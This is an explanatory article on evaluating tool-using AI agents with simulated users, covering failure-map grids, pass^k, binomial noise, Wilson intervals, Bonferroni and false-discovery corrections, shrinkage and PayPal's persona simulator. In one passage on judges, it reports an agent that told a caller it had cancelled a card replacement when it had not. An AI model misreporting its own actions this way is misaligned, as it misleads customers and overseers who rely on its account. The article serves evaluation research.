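# Failure maps: finding where an AI agent breaks down across many simulated conversations

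## What a failure map is and how one is made

A failure map is a grid in which the colour of each cell shows the share of test conversations that an AI agent failed under one combination of conditions. These agents are language models with access to tools, so they can change an order or freeze a bank card as well as talk about it. A fixed list of questions and expected answers is a poor test of such an agent, because what a user says next depends on what the agent has just said. Evaluators therefore run hundreds or thousands of conversations in which a second language model simulates the user, then sort the results by condition.

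Suppose a bank tests its support agent in 180 simulated conversations, 20 for each pairing of three kinds of customer with three situations. The numbers below are invented, and each entry shows how many of the 20 conversations the agent failed.

| | Change of address | Lost card | Disputed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative customer | 1/20 (5%) | 2/20 (10%) | 3/20 (15%) |
| Impatient customer | 2/20 (10%) | 3/20 (15%) | 4/20 (20%) |
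| Customer who withholds information | 2/20 (10%) | 3/20 (15%) | 16/20 (80%) |

The agent failed 36 of 180 conversations, a success rate of 80%. An agent that failed 4 of 20 conversations in every cell would have the same success rate but need quite different repairs. Unlike the overall rate, the map shows with which users and in which situations the agent breaks down. Here 16 of the 36 failures are in one cell, and the agent fails only 20 of the other 160 conversations, or 12.5%.

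Two separate lists of averages, one by customer and one by situation, would not have been enough either. The agent fails 35% of conversations with withholding customers, 15 points above the overall 20%, and 38% of those about disputed charges, 18 points above. If the two effects simply added up, the agent would fail about 53% of conversations in the corner cell, where withholding customers dispute charges, but it fails 80%. This gap is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on the other, so the row and column averages don't predict the cell's failure rate.

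### From the axes to a coloured cell

Many tests of this kind follow the pattern of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), whose name is short for tool, agent and user. It has 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, and it gives the agent a database, tools that read or change it, and a policy document to obey. These tasks were hard for the agents of 2024. By 2026, according to Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, leading models routinely passed 80% of the tasks in the older domains on the first try. Sierra's researchers have since added harder ones. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) has 97 banking tasks in which the agent must find the rules among some 700 documents, and the best model at release passed 25.5%.

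Making a map begins with the axes. Every axis multiplies the number of cells, and the set of all combinations that evaluators could test is the scenario space. LivePerson's *Test AI agents, live agents, and conventional bots*, the documentation of a commercial simulation product, gives an example with 5 scenarios and 4 personas, hence 20 pairings. A batch of 40 conversations then puts two in each. An axis need not describe the user at all. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, tabulated eleven telephone agents against three groups of calls: simple, complex and adversarial. (The researchers work for the firm that sells the simulation platform they used.)

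The next step is to write the simulated users and what they want, which requires distinguishing personas, scenarios and tasks. A persona is the instruction that sets how the user behaves regardless of their goal, such as being terse or slow to volunteer facts. A scenario is the situation, such as a disputed charge. A task is the specific goal within that situation, together with a test of whether the agent reached it. People in the field use these terms loosely. In *From AI Agent Demo to Production*, a talk on simulation testing, Yu uses "scenario" to mean the user profile, goal and background information together.

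The original τ-bench tasks do not separate the three. In one task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief" and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent fails, evaluators can't tell whether the brevity or the double request was to blame. To put personas on an axis, they have to keep the task the same and change only the user. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the same 132 customer-service tasks, with one conversation per task and persona, Astra succeeded in 125 conversations (94.70%) with a self-doubting user and 95 (71.97%) with a user who kept asking for reasons.

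Even then, a persona can change the task. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for someone, scores every run against the original instruction. One simulated professional asked only for a draft reply. The agent wrote the draft without sending it, and the checker recorded a failure. Of the cells that lost points under a persona, 11.2% lost them because the user had told the agent to stop, and another 17.1% lost them only on requirements the user never raised. More than a quarter of these losses therefore came from a changed or unstated request rather than from a failure to do what the user asked.

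Once the cards are written, a language model called the user simulator plays the user and starts talking to the agent. In τ-bench, the simulator sees its own instruction and the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and the agent never sees the instruction. The simulator ends the conversation by producing a stop signal. Shi and colleagues add conditional rules at the points that matter to the verdict. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. In five of their six domains, Deng and colleagues start every persona with the same opening question and the same first reply by the agent, so the conversations diverge only afterwards. A run is one complete conversation, from first message to verdict, and a cell is all the runs made under one combination of conditions.

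A simulator error is task-critical if it can make the task impossible even for a correct agent, as when the simulated user gives a wrong order number. An automated audit by Deng and colleagues found 95.70% of conversations valid, averaged over five domains and all models, and their main comparisons include the invalid ones. Such an audit cannot show whether a valid simulated user behaves like a real one. Potato's *Simulated-User Personas & Multi-Turn Evaluation*, the manual of an open-source annotation tool, warns that default simulated users are too cooperative and make agents look better than they are.

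A judge, which can be a program or another language model, then decides whether the run failed. τ-bench uses a program, which for the Davis task checks that the only change to the database is the return of the water bottle, refunded to the right credit card, and that the agent's messages contain 54.04 and 41.64, the savings the customer asked about. This check is fast and objective, but it passes an agent that breaks the shop's policy by issuing the return without asking for confirmation. Meyer and colleagues instead had a language model read the call together with the record of tool use, which exposed an agent that told a caller it had cancelled a pending card replacement when it had not. They had no human-labelled verdicts to check that judge against. Judges can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus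 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, and the test marked it as failed. Anthropic adds that when a strong model scores 0% over many attempts, the cause is more likely a broken task than an incapable model.

What remains is counting. If *k* of the *n* runs in a cell failed, the cell gets the colour for *k/n*. The figures for Pipecat, the telephone agent that did best in VAmoS Bench, show the arithmetic. The benchmark has 30 simple, 38 complex and 32 adversarial calls, and the agent took each three times:

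- simple: 27 failures in 90 runs, 30.0%
- complex: 42 in 114, 36.8%
- adversarial: 18 in 96, 18.8%

That makes 87 failures in 300, or 29%. Meyer and colleagues report success rates, so a reader has to subtract them from 100 to get the failure rates and, here, calculate the counts from the percentages.

### Why one run is not enough

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail the same task on the next. Language models pick their words partly at random, and in τ-bench that is the only source of variation between runs of a task, since the instruction and the database stay the same. A slightly different opening from the user can lead the agent to ask a different question and, twenty messages later, to make a different entry in the database. If each cell in the map is based on a single run, some cells would change from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, on a second run.

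Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. (This *k* counts repetitions, not failures.) For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

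With three successes in four runs, pass^1 is 3/4, pass^2 is 3/6 and pass^4 is 0. Potato's manual instead uses "pass^k" for the plain fraction of successes, so three successes in five runs give 0.6, while τ-bench's formula for pass^5 gives 0.

The measure also gives some indication of how unevenly failures are spread across tasks. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try and about 25% on all eight of eight tries. If every task had had the same 61% chance of being solved, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power). So the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty, with the model solving some nearly every time and others hardly ever. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail*, a public leaderboard, shows this kind of unevenness as a heat map of tasks against agents, where the colour represents the fraction of reruns in which an agent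 solved the task.

### Averages of averages

Most failure maps show totals along the edges, and those totals depend on a choice that is easy to miss. LivePerson documents its choice unusually clearly. Since about June 2026, its simulation reports have included a heat map with contact-centre agents down the side and scenarios along the top. These agents can be human trainees, AI systems or older chatbots, so the map is useful here as an example of how totals are calculated, not as evidence about AI.

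Each cell shows the average percentage of a scenario's goals that the agent met across all conversations using that scenario. A language model judges which goals were met. This average differs from a failure rate because a cell at 75% could mean that the agent met three of four goals in every conversation, or that it met all four in three-quarters of the conversations and none in the rest. Since the product pairs every scenario with every persona, each cell also averages across personas, so a fairly high score can hide poor results with one type of customer.

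A scenario's figure is the average of its cells. In LivePerson's example, four agents score 75%, 25%, 0% and 75% in one scenario, and (75 + 25 + 0 + 75)/4 = 43.75, which the report rounds to 44%. An agent's figure is likewise its average across scenarios, so an agent that scores 83% in one and 75% in another gets 79%. Every cell has equal weight, regardless of how many conversations it covers.

Averaging the cells' success rates gives the same total as pooling all the runs when every cell has the same number of runs. The totals can differ when cell sizes differ. If an agent succeeds in 1 of 2 runs of one scenario and 36 of 40 of another, the cells' success rates are 50% and 90%, which average to 70%. Pooling the runs gives 37 successes in 42, or 88%. The average treats the scenarios as equally important, while pooling weights them by how often the evaluators ran them, which may be unrelated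 to how often customers bring them. If the poorly handled scenario made up one real call in a hundred, the expected success rate would be 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 90% = 89.6%. If it made up half of the calls, the rate would be 70%. The 70% average also depends heavily on a cell with only two runs, where a different result in one run would change the average by 25 points.

Meyer and colleagues avoid the problem across their three repetitions because each has exactly 100 calls, so the pooled rate equals the mean of the three rates. Deng and colleagues average their domains with equal weight and call the result a descriptive summary, which seems appropriately modest because the scores measure different things in different domains.

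### Same data, different picture

Much of the impression a heat map gives depends on decisions made after the runs are finished, such as where to set the colour thresholds. In the invented bank map, five of the nine cells are red if the threshold is a 15% failure rate, but only one is red if it is 50%. A scale can also be relative. Deng and colleagues colour a persona green if the agents met its expressed needs better than the average for that domain, and red if they did worse. A score of 80 would therefore be green where the average is 70 and red where it is 90. This helps identify the worst-served users within a domain, but it makes comparing colours between domains misleading.

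The order of the rows matters because readers look for regions. Rows sorted by failure rate form a smooth gradient with a dark corner, while the same rows in alphabetical order look like scattered spots. Personas have no natural order, so two dark rows may be adjacent only because of the sorting. Sorting also suggests a ranking, even when scores are close. The top three agents in VAmoS Bench completed 71.0%, 70.3% and 69.3% of calls, and Meyer and colleagues caution against treating the order as settled.

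Merging categories can hide a failure. In the same benchmark, the adversarial category looks like the strong one, with 73.4% of calls completed across all eleven agents. It combines a caller posing as a branch manager, whom the agents turned away in all 33 calls, with callers trying to get the name or address on file, whom they handled correctly in only 11 of 33. Meyer and colleagues also chose to count every call with an adversarial label as adversarial, even if it had other labels. If they had assigned the 25 overlapping calls to the simple and complex groups instead, the adversarial category would have held 7 calls, not 32.

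Some runs never produce a verdict. This happened in 57 of the 3,300 telephone calls in VAmoS Bench, mostly because the call failed to connect, and Meyer and colleagues counted them as failures. That choice matters a good deal for the agent built on NVIDIA's models, which completed 129 of 300 calls, or 43.0%, but 48.3% of the 267 it answered. A company choosing a telephone system would want the lower figure, while an engineer checking whether the agent understands the bank's policy would want the higher one. Deng and colleagues leave unavailable scores out of their averages. A cell with no runs is a worse problem if the software gives it the same pale colour as a cell with no failures, because the reader then takes an untested combination for a safe one. Hatching or plain grey avoids this.

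Colour also doesn't show the number of runs. One failure in 2 and 100 failures in 200 get the same shade, although the first count could easily have been 0 or 2. Printing *k/n* in every cell, as in the bank example, lets a reader see the difference and recompute the totals with other weights.

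## What chance alone does to a grid of 400 runs

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent with 8 personas in 10 scenarios and runs each pairing 5 times, which gives 400 runs in 80 cells. Suppose also that the agent's true failure rate is 20% in every cell. A perfect map would be a single colour, but the map from these 400 runs will have both pale and dark cells, because five runs at a true rate of 20% can produce anywhere from zero to five failures.

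If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *k* failures in *n* runs:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

A spotless cell needs five successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.328, so the evaluator should expect 80 × 0.328 = 26 of them. Three failures can fall among five runs in 10 ways, each with probability 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.00512, so about 5% of cells will have exactly three. The full list is:

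| Failures in 5 runs | Failure rate shown | Probability | Expected cells out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 32.77% | 26.2 |
| 1 | 20% | 40.96% | 32.8 |
| 2 | 40% | 20.48% | 16.4 |
| 3 | 60% | 5.12% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.03% | 0.03 |

Four or five cells will therefore show at least three failures. Any one cell has only a 0.672% chance of four or more failures, but the chance that none of the 80 cells has that many is 0.99328⁸⁰ = 0.58, so there is a 42% chance that at least one cell shows a failure rate of 80% or more. That cell will pair a persona with a scenario, and it is usually easy to think of a reason why that customer would be difficult in that situation.

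Real grids contain a lot of this noise. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on four scientific tasks under all 432 combinations of five settings, such as how much information the agent received and how long it could work. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeats of the same configuration. These settings describe the agent, not the user, so the share may differ for a grid of personas.

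### What five runs can establish

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For small cells, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With an observed rate *p̂* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 3 failures in 5 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is (0.600 + 0.384 ± 0.576)/1.768, or 23% to 88%, so the agent could fail about a quarter of such conversations or nearly nine in ten. A cell with no failures is hardly more informative. An agent with a true failure rate of 45% would succeed in all five runs 5% of the time (0.55⁵ = 0.05), so the evaluator can only say, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the agent fails fewer than about 45% of such conversations.

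Many evaluators have used a simpler formula, *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it when most scores for language models had no error bars. His examples had between 164 and 9,622 questions. In a cell with 3 failures in 5 runs, the formula gives 17% to 103%. In a cell with no failures it gives 0% to 0%, although five successes don't prove that the agent never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated data with a known true rate. Even with 100 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For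 3 failures in 5, the Bayesian interval is 22% to 88%.

The practice has been slow to spread. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (September 2026) described the status quo as either reporting no measure of uncertainty or running statistics directly on a language-model judge's raw scores.

Estimating a cell's rate to within 10 points, when the true rate is near 20%, takes about 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1² = 61.5, so 62 runs. For 80 cells, that is 4,960 runs instead of 400. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number of runs, to 246 per cell and 19,680 in all. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives figures that follow the same inverse-square law, with about 9 repeat passes through a whole benchmark needed to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

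Some cells need more runs than others. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding runs until each cell's interval has shrunk to a width chosen in advance. The rule has to depend on width because an evaluator who keeps adding runs to a cell until it looks bad will count too many cells as bad.

Totals become readable much sooner. At a true rate of 20%, the 95% margins in the invented grid are:

| What the evaluator reads | Runs | Margin |
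|---|---|---|
| One cell | 5 | ±35 points |
| One scenario, all personas | 40 | ±12 points |
| One persona, all scenarios | 50 | ±11 points |
| Whole grid | 400 | ±4 points |

If the agent fails 30 of a persona's 50 runs, the Wilson interval is 46% to 72%, well above 20%. A single cell with 3 failures in 5 runs could easily be noise. But even with 50 runs per row, one bad cell can go unnoticed. If the agent fails 80% of a persona's conversations in one scenario and 20% in the other nine, the row average is 26%, which is too close to 20% to tell apart with 50 runs.

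Interactions are harder still to establish. Even with two personas and two scenarios, an interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the noise of four cells. Its standard deviation is twice that of one cell, and with 5 runs per cell the margin is about ±70 points. An apparent interaction in a published grid, such as PayPal's test of customer profiles against ways of asking, has to exceed the wider margin for interactions. Large grids can establish them. Wiedmann and colleagues found that extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

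### Eighty tests at once

An evaluator could test each cell separately, asking how often an agent with a 20% failure rate would do at least this badly. The usual cutoff is 5%. Such an agent would fail three or more runs in five 5.8% of the time, just above the cutoff, and four or more 0.67% of the time, well below it. But with so many cells, a test that is rarely wrong about any one of them will often be wrong about at least one, which is where the 42% came from.

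The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so a cell is flagged only if chance would produce its result with a probability of at most 0.05/80 = 0.000625. Four or more failures in five runs have a probability of 0.00672, which is too high. Only five out of five, at 0.00032, meets the threshold. The chance of any false alarm on the whole map falls to 2.5%, but real weaknesses also become hard to detect. A cell with a true failure rate of 60%, three times the rate elsewhere, would fail all five runs only 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time. With 20 runs per cell, 11 failures would be enough to flag a cell, and the evaluator would catch the bad one 76% of the time, but the map would need 1,600 runs.

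By this standard, the dark cell in the earlier bank example is solid. An agent with a 20% failure rate would fail 16 or more of 20 conversations about once in 70 million cells, and that map had only nine. (Evaluators don't know the baseline rate in real life, so they have to estimate it from the grid, which adds some uncertainty of its own.)

False-discovery control is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells, rather than the chance of even one false alarm. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the cells from most to least surprising and gives the *i*th cell a threshold *i* times the Bonferroni one. A cell with four failures in five would then be flagged if at least 11 cells on the map had four or more, because the threshold would be 11 × 0.000625 = 0.0069. A lone cell with four failures would still not be flagged. Chance alone would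 produce about half a cell like that on average, so if there are 11, about 5% of them are likely to be flukes.

False-discovery control makes sense if engineers will read the transcripts from each flagged cell, because a few false alarms would waste an afternoon. Bonferroni correction is better suited to a public claim that an agent mistreats one particular kind of customer.

### Why the worst cell looks better the second time

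In the invented grid, the cells with at least three failures have an average failure rate of 62%. If the evaluator runs them again without changing anything, their expected rate is 20%. The 26 cells with no failures should rise, on average, from 0% to 20%. If an engineer rewrote the agent's instructions between the two runs, the rewrite would seem to have repaired the worst cells and damaged the best ones.

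This is regression to the mean. Senn (2014), in lecture slides on medical statistics, describes it in patients chosen for treatment because of one extreme measurement, such as high blood pressure. Their next reading tends to be closer to the average whether or not the treatment works, and he calls this a regularly overlooked source of bias. Even a cell that really is bad can be expected to improve somewhat, because evaluators are more likely to pick it after an unlucky round.

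The remedy is to use the first round only to choose cells, then judge them on fresh runs. Suppose five cells showed at least three failures and each gets 20 new runs. With a Bonferroni correction for five tests rather than 80, a cell needs at least 9 failures in 20 to be significant. A cell with a true failure rate of 60% has a 68% chance of being chosen and, if chosen, a 94% chance of reaching that threshold, or about 64% overall. The two rounds take 500 runs in total. Giving every cell 20 runs would raise the chance to 76% but take 1,600 runs. The original runs can't be counted in the second test, because the cells were chosen for their failures in those runs. To test a repair, an evaluator can run the old and new agents side by side in fresh conversations.

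### Repeating a task is not the same as adding one

All of this assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose an evaluator gives a cell 20 runs by writing 4 tasks and repeating each 5 times. Some tasks are harder than others, so an agent that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, and the fifth repeat adds little information. The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per task and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 20 runs give about as much information as 20/3 ≈ 7 independent runs.

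A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from experiments that mostly repeated each question 64 times. They ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, where the model must combine facts from several documents. The 20 runs would be worth about 9 independent runs at the low end of the GAIA range and about 5 at the high end. Neither test has a simulated user, whose varying replies could make repeats less alike and lower the correlation.

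Tasks made from one template can be close to repeats even if they are worded differently. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different details. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary 95% interval was equally narrow in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the true score 51% of the time. Scenario writers who generate 20 disputed charges by changing the shop and the amount run the same risk.

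Repeats can also fill a map with dark cells that have nothing to do with its axes. Suppose each of the 80 cells contains a single task, different from all the others, repeated five times. The average failure rate is still 20%, and persona and scenario still make no difference, but the tasks vary in difficulty enough to produce a correlation of 0.5. If the tasks' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the expected numbers of cells are:

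| Failures in 5 runs | Independent runs | One task repeated, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.2 | 49.0 |
| 1 | 32.8 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 4.7 |

Now about 14 cells show three or more failures, and nearly five pass the strict Bonferroni test. These cells would probably pass the test again on fresh runs, because the agent really does fail those tasks. But the evaluator can't conclude that the persona or the scenario is to blame without fresh runs that also use fresh tasks. This lopsided pattern is common in practice. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute ran GAIA tasks 10 times per model and found that, on most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt.

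Whether repeats are wasteful depends on the question. A bank that cares about four particular tasks should repeat those four. If it wants to know how the agent handles disputed charges in general, repeating them still leaves it with a sample of four, and it would learn more by running new tasks. For a budget of 400 runs, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Their example assumes a correlation of 0.83, higher than any they measured, but at 0.5 the standard error is still 65% lower.

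Miller warned against treating repeated answers to one question as independent, and found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. In a small cell, four tasks give little information about how much tasks differ. To address this, Qiu estimated the correlation from separate pilot data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For scores based on single attempts, this raised the intervals' coverage to between 93% and 98% on the templated problems.

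In VAmoS Bench, the telephone agent Pipecat's failure rates on complex and adversarial calls were 18 points apart. Whether chance could explain this gap depends on how strongly runs of the same call are correlated. If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 6 to 30 points. But each call was run three times, so a correlation of 0.5 would double the variance and widen the interval to about 1 to 35 points. With a correlation of 0.7, the interval would include zero.

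Shared tasks can also help, because evaluators can compare two personas task by task, which removes the differences in difficulty. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 125 of 132 tasks with the self-doubting user and in 95 with the questioning one. That gap is statistically significant whatever the outcomes on individual tasks were. The agent must have succeeded with both users on at least 125 + 95 − 132 = 88 tasks, so it succeeded with only the first user on at most 37 tasks and with only the second on at most 7. McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks with different outcomes, gives at least (30 − 1)²/44 = 19.1, and significance at the 5% level requires 3.84. The gap would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a thousand comparisons.

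### Pulling cells towards the average

Corrections for multiple tests decide which cells to flag, but leave a cell with 3 failures in 5 coloured for 60%. Shrinkage changes the estimate itself by combining each cell's count with what the evaluator knows about cells in general. A convenient way to express that knowledge is a Beta(2, 8) distribution, which acts like 10 earlier runs with 2 failures. The new estimate is:

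$$\frac{2 + \text{failures}}{10 + \text{runs}}$$

The estimate for a cell with 3 failures in 5 runs becomes 5/15 = 33%, and for one with 30 in 50 it becomes 32/60 = 53%. Both had a raw rate of 60%, but the larger cell's estimate stays closer to that because it has more runs. The estimate for a cell with no failures in 5 runs rises to 2/15 = 13%, which is more sensible than 0%. The first cell's estimate still has a wide interval, from 13% to 58%.

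The Beta(2, 8) prior assumes that true rates vary from cell to cell with a standard deviation of 12 points, but in the invented grid they don't vary at all. Evaluators can instead base the prior on the data, by estimating how much more the observed rates vary than they would by chance. With 5 runs per cell, chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of 17.9 points, and the variation assumed by Beta(2, 8) would raise it to 20.9. These are hard to tell apart with only 80 cells, so with so few runs the results depend heavily on the evaluator's assumptions.

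Simple shrinkage pulls every cell towards the same average, even if one persona is difficult everywhere. A hierarchical logistic model takes rows and columns into account. For persona *p* and scenario *s*, it treats the number of failures as binomial with probability π, where:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{ps}}{1-\pi_{ps}} = \mu + \alpha_p + \beta_s + \gamma_{ps}$$

Here μ sets the overall level, α is the persona's effect, β is the scenario's effect, and γ is their interaction. Each group of effects has its own bell curve centred on zero, and the model estimates the width of each curve from the whole grid. If the personas hardly differ, the curve for α is narrow and the model pulls their effects close to zero. A cell with few runs stays near the rate that its row and column predict, and γ moves far from zero only after many runs. If a cell contains several tasks, the model needs another term for the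 task. If every cell has its own single task, no model can separate that task's effect from the interaction.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps all rates between 0 and 1 but changes what counts as an interaction. Suppose a persona raises the failure rate from 5% to 10% in an easy scenario and from 40% to 58% in a hard one. The odds roughly double in both scenarios, so the model can fit them without γ, but in percentage points the increases are 5 and 18, which looks like a strong interaction. Anyone who claims an interaction should therefore say which scale it is on. The bank's dark cell is an interaction in both log-odds and percentage points.

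Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models like this for evaluations with fewer than 20 observations per group. They argue that these models need no separate correction for multiple comparisons because they estimate everything at once. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on ending evaluations early, also pools results across cells and relies on shrinkage instead of a separate correction. The argument is sound as long as the model is roughly right. In the invented grid, a well-fitted model would estimate little variation of any kind and put all 80 cells near 20%.

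Luettgau and colleagues advise treating two results as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, which is risky for failure maps. By that rule, a cell with 3 failures in 5 runs (23% to 88%) would be equivalent to a row with 30 in 50 (46% to 72%), even though the overlap only reflects how imprecise an estimate from five runs is.

### Small cells, large cells

When all cells have the same number of runs, simple shrinkage reduces the contrast between cells but doesn't change their order. Real grids are often uneven, because some runs crash or evaluators concentrate runs where they expect failures. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) shows that on such maps both the raw and the shrunken estimates mislead, in opposite directions.

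In one simulation of kidney cancer deaths in US counties, a county's true rate had nothing to do with its population. The average county had 80,000 people, but the 10% of counties with the highest raw rates averaged only about 16,000, since one or two deaths are enough to give a tiny county an extreme rate. Shrinkage, which pulls each county's estimate toward the national average, reversed the problem. The top 10% then averaged 190,000 people, because small counties rarely had enough data to keep their estimates far from the national average.

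The same thing happens on a failure map. Among cells with a true failure rate of 20%, 5.8% of those with 5 runs will show a raw rate above 50%, compared with practically none of those with 50 runs. Shrinking the estimates with the Beta(2, 8) prior creates a different problem. If two cells both have a true rate of 60% and we flag every estimate of at least 40%, a cell with 50 runs is flagged when it has at least 22 failures, which happens 99% of the time. A cell with 5 runs is flagged when it has at least four, which happens only 34% of the time. Cells with few runs therefore produce most of the false alarms on a raw map, and their real failures are easily missed on a shrunken one.

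Colouring cells by statistical significance doesn't solve this, since even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs. Gelman and Price suggested drawing several maps, each filled with rates picked at random from the range that is plausible under the model. A cell with many runs and a high failure rate will be dark on nearly all of them, and one with no data will be among the darkest tenth on about one map in ten. If the model is right, the number of runs no longer affects how often a cell is highlighted. The method is useful for exploring data, but they thought most audiences would find it confusing, and they knew of no satisfactory single map for general use. More modestly, they suggested showing uncertainty with hatching or shading, or printing a second map of standard deviations beside the first.

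## PayPal's test: customer profile against way of asking

Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026) at the payments company PayPal published a grid that crosses kinds of customer with ways of asking for help in *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*. They conclude from 64,698 simulated conversations that the effects of customer type and phrasing add together. If they are right, an evaluator doesn't need to test the whole grid and could test customers and phrasings separately, then predict every cell from those separate results.

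The conversations come from StateGen, PayPal's system for producing training data for agents. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model plays the customer, another is the agent, and a third answers the agent's tool calls in place of a real payment system. A fourth keeps track of the simulated accounts so that those answers stay consistent. A conversation lasts at most ten turns. A judge model then scores it on eight qualities and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent achieved the customer's goal. The largest set has 49,331 conversations in 312 scenarios from 17 projects. Two smaller sets, with 12,224 and 3,143 conversations, test an assistant for customer relationship management (CRM).

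### Building a simulated customer

Many tests describe the simulated customer in a single phrase, such as "you are an angry customer". Khedar and colleagues instead use 23 settings, which they call a persona vector, and eight named profiles that set typical values for some of those settings. They give the example of a tech-savvy customer who disputes a charge.

StateGen first draws six demographic attributes at random, each independently of the others: country or region, age bracket, contact channel, device, command of the language and time available. For example, 40% of customers are American and 10% are Indian. The instructions for an Indian customer mention rupees and a local payment system.

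Next come twelve behavioural traits, such as patience, assertiveness and digital literacy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The profile supplies a base value for each trait, and StateGen adds noise from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of σ = 0.08:

$$t_i = \text{clip}(t_i^{\text{base}} + \varepsilon_i,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.08^2)$$

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. About 95% of values stay within 0.157 of the base, so two tech-savvy customers are similar but not identical.

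StateGen sorts each trait's value into low (below 0.35), medium, or high (0.70 and above), and gives the model that plays the customer a written instruction for that level instead of the number. The tech-savvy profile has a base value of 0.85 for domain knowledge, so noise pushes it down to medium in only about 3% of conversations. A trait with a base of 0.72 would drop to medium 40% of the time. Noise moves 14.7% of all traits out of the level set by the profile, or about 1.8 of the 12 in a typical conversation. Khedar and colleagues also tried σ = 0.05, which made 12.4% of opening messages near-duplicates, and σ = 0.15, which moved 31.8% of traits to another level and made some "patient" customers lose their temper in the first turn.

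The last five settings are emotional states: frustration, anxiety, trust, confidence and stress. Each starts at a random value within the profile's range, and the scenario then shifts it. A dispute raises frustration by 0.25 and anxiety by 0.20, and lowers trust by 0.20. The tech-savvy customer in the example ends up with frustration at 0.72 and trust at 0.31, so the dispute moved frustration from medium (0.47) to high and trust from medium (0.51) to low. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that these states then stay fixed for the whole conversation, so a bad agent can't make the customer angrier.

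Seven rules add a further sentence when certain traits occur together. A customer who is both impatient and assertive, for example, escalates quickly when blocked. Finally, a separate setting, independent of the profile, determines how the customer phrases the request:

- simple: 3 to 8 words, such as "Dispute this charge"
- medium: 8 to 15 words, with a detail such as when the charge occurred
- complex: 15 to 30 words, with some backstory
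- vague: 3 to 15 words without any specialist vocabulary, such as "something's not right with my account"

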